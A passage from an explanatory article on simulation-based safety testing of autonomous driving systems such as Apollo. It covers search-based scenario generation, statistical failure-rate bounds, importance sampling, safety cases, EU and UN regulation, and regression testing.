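Because the other traffic in these tests obeys the law, the search can't find failures that begin with someone else's mistake. Tian and colleagues acknowledge this, but they expect to miss only a few violations and consider them of little practical significance. That is hard to accept for a car that will share the road with people who run red lights. A good driver often has time to brake for them, and these tests can't show whether Apollo would.

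Making other vehicles avoid the ego vehicle can hide Apollo's mistakes. Suppose Apollo pulls out in front of a van. In the simulation, the van brakes in time and the run counts as safe. On a real road, the driver might be looking at a phone and brake too late. A near miss still improves the scenario's score, but the search can't turn it into a collision if the van always brakes in time.

A better compromise would be to allow common illegal behaviour, such as speeding or running a red light, but limit how suddenly vehicles can move. For each collision, the tester would check whether a careful driver could have avoided it once the danger became visible. Avoidable collisions would count as defects in Apollo even if the other driver broke the law first. This requires a model of what a careful driver can see and how quickly they react, and a poor model would bring back the unfair tests that the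 traffic rules were meant to exclude.

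## What does a test campaign say about how safe the system is?

A single genuine collision proves that a driving system can fail. Anyone deciding whether to allow the car on the road also needs to know how often it will fail and whether serious failures remain undiscovered. A search alone can't establish either. For example, the left-turn crash in San Francisco shows that Apollo can misjudge the second of two oncoming vehicles, but the search could return that crash whether Apollo makes this mistake in one left turn in a thousand or one in ten million.

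### The hit rate depends on the search

Tian and colleagues found violations in 8.3% of scenarios with μMOEA and 1.6% with MOSAT, and the LEADE paper reports 0.8% for AV-Fuzzer. All three figures are for Apollo 7.0, so the differences between them don't reflect differences in the system's safety. Even randomly generated scenarios can give a misleading figure. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, 4.6% of them ended in a collision, but a car that crashed in one of every 22 manoeuvres would crash within an afternoon of real traffic.

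The hit rate can also rank two systems in the wrong order. Suppose system A fails once in ten million trips, but its near misses guide the search to the failure, and the search then fills its population with copies of it. The hit rate might be 8%. System B loses track of the vehicle ahead once in 1,000 trips, with no warning in the score, so the search finds this failure only by chance, in about 0.1% of tests. System A's hit rate is 80 times higher even though it fails 10,000 times less often.

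A low hit rate may simply mean that the tool doesn't suit the road. In *Dance of the ADS* (2024), AV-Fuzzer produced 60 failing scenarios on a straight road, four at a T-junction and none at a crossroads. AV-Fuzzer specialises in scenarios where vehicles merge dangerously on straight roads. According to the paper, its own tool found fewer failures than AV-Fuzzer only on the straight road, so the crossroads presumably had failures that AV-Fuzzer missed.

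### What 3,000 clean runs can show

Testers can estimate how often a system fails by drawing scenarios at random from a stated distribution of driving conditions. For a taxi in San Francisco, the distribution would specify how often the taxi turns left, how often it rains, how many pedestrians cross and how fast other vehicles drive.

RAND's calculation for driverless fleets also works here, solved for the failure rate instead of the distance. After n independent runs without a failure, the highest failure rate p that is still compatible with the clean record at 95% confidence is

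p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

This is called the *rule of three*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.1%. At LEADE's pace of 23 seconds per scenario, 3,000 runs take 19 hours.

The bound means that if the true failure rate were above 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 runs would be less than 5%. With one failure, the bound rises to 0.16%. If the oracle misses half of all failures, 3,000 apparently clean runs only support a bound of 0.2%.

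A rate of 0.1% is still far too high for a public road. If each run covers 30 seconds of driving, it allows one failure every eight hours. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the rules for approving fully automated vehicles in the EU, gives an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this limit would take 30 million hours without a death, or about 3,400 years of continuous driving.

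### Why the bound doesn't apply to a search

A search chooses each test based on earlier results, so its tests aren't independent, and they don't follow the distribution of real driving. In the extreme case, 3,000 near-copies of one harmless scenario provide little more evidence than a single test.

Suppose a car fails at every roundabout and 1% of its trips include one, but the test map has no roundabouts. The search could run 3,000 scenarios without a failure, and the rule of three would then give an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate, when the true rate is 1%.

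If a search designed to cause crashes finds none, that may be stronger evidence of safety than a random sample without crashes, if the search is good at finding the failures this system has. Testers need separate evidence that it is, and AV-Fuzzer's result at the crossroads is a reason not to assume so.

### Correcting for a biased choice of tests

*Importance sampling* lets testers run more dangerous scenarios than real traffic contains and then correct for the difference. If p(x) is the probability of scenario x on the road and q(x) is its probability in the tests, each failure counts with a weight of p(x)/q(x):

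estimated failure rate = (1/N) Σ over failing tests of p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

Suppose a vehicle cuts in less than ten metres ahead of the car in one trip out of 1,000. A tester runs 1,000 scenarios, half of them with such a cut-in, and sees 50 failures, all after a cut-in. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated failure rate is (50 × 0.002)/1,000, or one in 10,000 trips, although 5% of the test runs failed. Ordinary random sampling would need an average of 10,000 runs to find one failure.

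The estimate can be fragile. A single failure in one of the 500 tests without a cut-in would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate to 21 failures in 10,000 trips. If the tester had left out scenarios without a cut-in, the estimate would not count any failures in them. Drawing one test in ten from ordinary traffic reduces this risk, because no weight can then exceed 10.

Importance sampling also requires the tester to know both distributions. If close cut-ins happen in one trip out of 500, the estimate above should be twice as high. Scenarios with many parameters are especially difficult. If p and q differ by 10% for each of the 180 genes in Chen and colleagues' scenarios, a weight can reach 1.1¹⁸⁰, or about 28 million, so one test can determine the whole result.

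The violations from μMOEA can't simply be reweighted afterwards. Its population changes with every generation and an LLM writes some of the tests, so nobody can calculate how likely the search was to produce a particular scenario. A better approach is to use the search to learn which conditions are dangerous, choose a fixed distribution q that favours them, and base the estimate only on new tests drawn from q.

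### Looking for the most likely failure

*Adaptive stress testing*, first used on an aircraft collision-avoidance system, looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. At each moment of a run, an algorithm, usually reinforcement learning or a tree search, chooses small disturbances, such as a pedestrian speeding up or an error in a distance measurement. A probability model gives each disturbance a likelihood. The algorithm tries to maximise the sum of the logarithms of these likelihoods, minus a large penalty if the run ends without a failure.

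Suppose the disturbances follow a normal distribution, so one that is z standard deviations from the average adds −z²/2 to the score, ignoring a constant. A pedestrian might cause a crash with one sudden movement four standard deviations from the average, which adds −8. Four disturbances of one standard deviation each might cause the same crash and add only −2 in total. The four small disturbances are together e⁶, or about 400, times as likely, so the algorithm ranks them higher. This also steers the search away from implausible traffic.

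The result can help a developer decide what to repair first, but it doesn't give the overall failure rate. If the most likely failure sequence has a probability of one in a million and 10,000 others each have a probability of one in ten million, the total probability of failure is about one in 1,000. The ranking also depends on the accuracy of the probability model, and the algorithm, like any search, may miss the most likely failure.

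### How many types of failure are left?

A statistical method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during wartime codebreaking can estimate how much a sample has missed. Applied to testing, the *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next failure is of a new type is

f₁/n,

where n is the number of failures so far and f₁ is the number of types that have appeared exactly once. If 100 failures include three types seen only once, the chance is about 3%. If there are no such types, the estimate is zero.

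This works for independent failures, but an evolutionary search makes copies of the failures it finds. A rare type that appears once may have 20 descendants an hour later, which lowers f₁ without providing any information about the types not yet found.

μMOEA found about 130 violations in its last ten hours and no new type. If these were independent, the chance of a new type per violation would be below 2.3% with 95% confidence. If they descended from only ten separate discoveries, the bound would be 26%. Testers could record each scenario's ancestors and count each family once, though even separate families come from the same search.

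A test campaign can stop finding new types of violation before it has found them all. On average, MOSAT found nothing new in its last six hours, yet μMOEA found four more types on the same road.

Comparing two tools can give another estimate of the total number of failure types. If one tool finds a types, the other independently finds b, and m types are found by both, the total is about ab/m. For μMOEA and MOSAT, this gives 10 × 6/6 = 10, which would mean that no types are left to find. But the two tools search in similar ways and probably miss many of the same failures, which makes the estimate too low.

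### When can testers stop?

A search that finds no failures is evidence of safety only if it would probably have found one if it existed. Testers can check this by planting defects, for example by making perception underestimate the speed of partly hidden vehicles. If the search finds that defect in 80% of runs, the chance that three independent runs all miss it is only 0.8%. Real defects may be harder to find than planted ones, so testers should include some defects that earlier searches missed.

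Stopping when no new type has appeared for several hours is a poor rule, as MOSAT's six hours without a new type show. A more defensible rule would set the budget in advance and require several independent runs, preferably with different tools, to find most of the planted defects and no new serious type. It would also require a separate random or weighted sample large enough for the failure rate the testers want to rule out.

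Testers also have to fix the size of that sample in advance and report every attempt. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1%. One batch of 3,000 runs has a 5% chance of showing no failures, but a team that runs up to ten such batches has a 40% chance of getting at least one with no failures. Making a trivial software change between batches doesn't remove the problem.

### The safety case

Manufacturers bring such evidence together in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. It consists of claims, arguments and supporting evidence, as Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems Current State of Play* (2026) explains. For left turns, it might include these claims:

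| Claim | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|
| Engineers have looked thoroughly for dangerous situations | Hazard analysis, search results, success at finding planted defects |
| The faults they found no longer occur | Repeated tests of the repaired software |
| Failures are rare enough | Random or weighted samples, records of real driving |
| The simulator is accurate enough for these tests | Comparisons with track and road tests |

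Search results mainly support the claim about looking for dangerous situations. They can also disprove the claim that failures are rare, if the search finds a crash in a situation the car will face every day.

The standard ISO 21448 similarly divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. A successful search turns an unknown hazard into a known one, which the developer can then remove. Song and colleagues describe the standard's aim as testing all relevant scenarios, especially critical ones, but a list of discovered hazards can't show how many remain unknown.

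### What regulators ask for

The EU regulation sets fixed scenarios and also requires a search for others. The details here come from the 2022 text, which the EU has since amended. That text covers vehicles that carry passengers or goods in a set area or on a set route, and automated valet parking.

One fixed requirement applies when another vehicle cuts in. The car must avoid a collision if the time to collision at that moment is above

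v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2,

where v is how much faster the car is going than the other vehicle, β is its maximum braking, ρ is the delay before it starts to brake and τ is the time it takes to reach full braking. For a car with seated and belted passengers, β is 6 metres per second squared, ρ is 0.1 seconds and τ is 0.3 seconds. At a speed difference of 60 kilometres per hour, the limit is 1.64 seconds, or a gap of about 27 metres. The other vehicle must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

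A search tool could use this formula as an oracle. A collision after a cut-in at 30 metres would count as a violation, while one at 20 metres would not. That would give testers a legal definition of an avoidable crash, at least for this manoeuvre.

Manufacturers must also generate scenarios beyond the fixed list to cover "reasonably foreseeable critical situations" and document how they did so. The regulation suggests using expert knowledge or data, and one of its methods pushes ordinary scenarios to extreme values. Evolutionary search seems to fit that description. But the regulation defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall risk than in a comparable vehicle with a human driver, and a list of extreme scenarios can't measure overall risk.

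The United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted its first global rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026. According to Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), automated vehicles must drive at least as safely as a competent human, and manufacturers must show this through simulation, track tests and real-world trials. Test environments, including virtual ones, must meet credibility criteria. A proposal from earlier that month, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools.

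These rules rely more on the safety case and on monitoring cars in use than on pass-or-fail tests, as Japan's representative explained in a March session report reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs. Regulators are expected to audit whether a manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. Inside Global Tech notes that one version of the rules becomes binding where it is applied, such as in the EU and Japan. The other is a template that countries such as the United States and China can choose to adopt.

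China's mandatory standard, which was awaiting approval in June, includes standardised test scenarios (王, 2026, *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*). The American road safety regulator, NHTSA, began work on performance requirements in March. By law, the requirements and their test procedures must be objective (NHTSA, 2026, *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance*). A search that produces different tests each time would probably fit poorly with that legal requirement, but regulators could turn some of the scenarios it finds into fixed tests. Developers might then tune their software to those tests, so new searches would still be useful.

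Monitoring after release records failures in real traffic, which a search does not. From mid-June to the end of 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems. Calculating a crash rate from this number would also require the distance driven. A count of simulated violations likewise doesn't give a failure rate on the road.

### Using the failures to improve the next version

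Search results are most directly useful for checking whether a particular fault is gone. A *regression test* reruns a known scenario on each new version of the software. Rerunning all 313 violations from an average μMOEA run would take two hours, and rerunning one example of each of the ten types would take four minutes.

One clean rerun may not be enough to confirm a fix, because some crashes happen only occasionally. If a crash occurred in 20% of runs before the fix, testers need 14 clean reruns to be 95% confident that its rate has fallen below 20%.

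A scenario can also stop testing for the fault it was meant to expose. Suppose the new version reaches the junction a second earlier and turns before the second oncoming vehicle is close. The test then passes even if Apollo still misjudges that vehicle's speed. Testers can guard against this by varying when that vehicle sets off, from two seconds earlier to two seconds later in quarter-second steps. The resulting 17 tests take six and a half minutes.

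Changing the road or the weather while keeping the same fault is harder. Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) try to do this with an LLM in *Bug2Scenario*. Their tool first extracts a pattern for a failure's cause from the scenario, the recorded run and the oracle's evidence. The LLM then proposes changes to the road users, the car's task, the route and the weather, and the tool uses fixed rules to build the new scenarios.

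In a comparison across six LLMs with the same starting failures and number of candidates, the tool increased the share of new scenarios that strictly preserved the original cause of failure by 6.7 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.104). With borderline cases included, the increase was 10.6 points and significant (p = 0.011). The gain is modest, so developers should still check that each new scenario tests the original fault.

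Developers can also add the failures to a neural network's training data, but they can easily overestimate the improvement if they then test on near-copies of those failures. Suppose a search finds 300 versions of one left-turn crash, and the developer trains on 200 and tests on the other 100. The network may pass all 100 because they are almost identical to its training examples, yet fail when the same situation occurs at another junction. Testing on whole families of scenarios that were kept out of the training data is fairer.

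Training on too many dangerous examples can also cause new problems. If close cut-ins make up half the training data but happen in only one of every 1,000 real trips, the network may brake for vehicles that are staying in their lanes. Developers can limit this by adding ordinary driving data or giving the rare examples less weight.

Retraining can change how the network behaves in situations unrelated to the original failure. The 3,000 clean runs tested the old version, so the new one needs its own random sample. It also needs a new search, because rerunning the old violations can only show whether known faults have returned. Finding half as many violations with the same search is encouraging, but the remaining failures may have become harder for that search to find.
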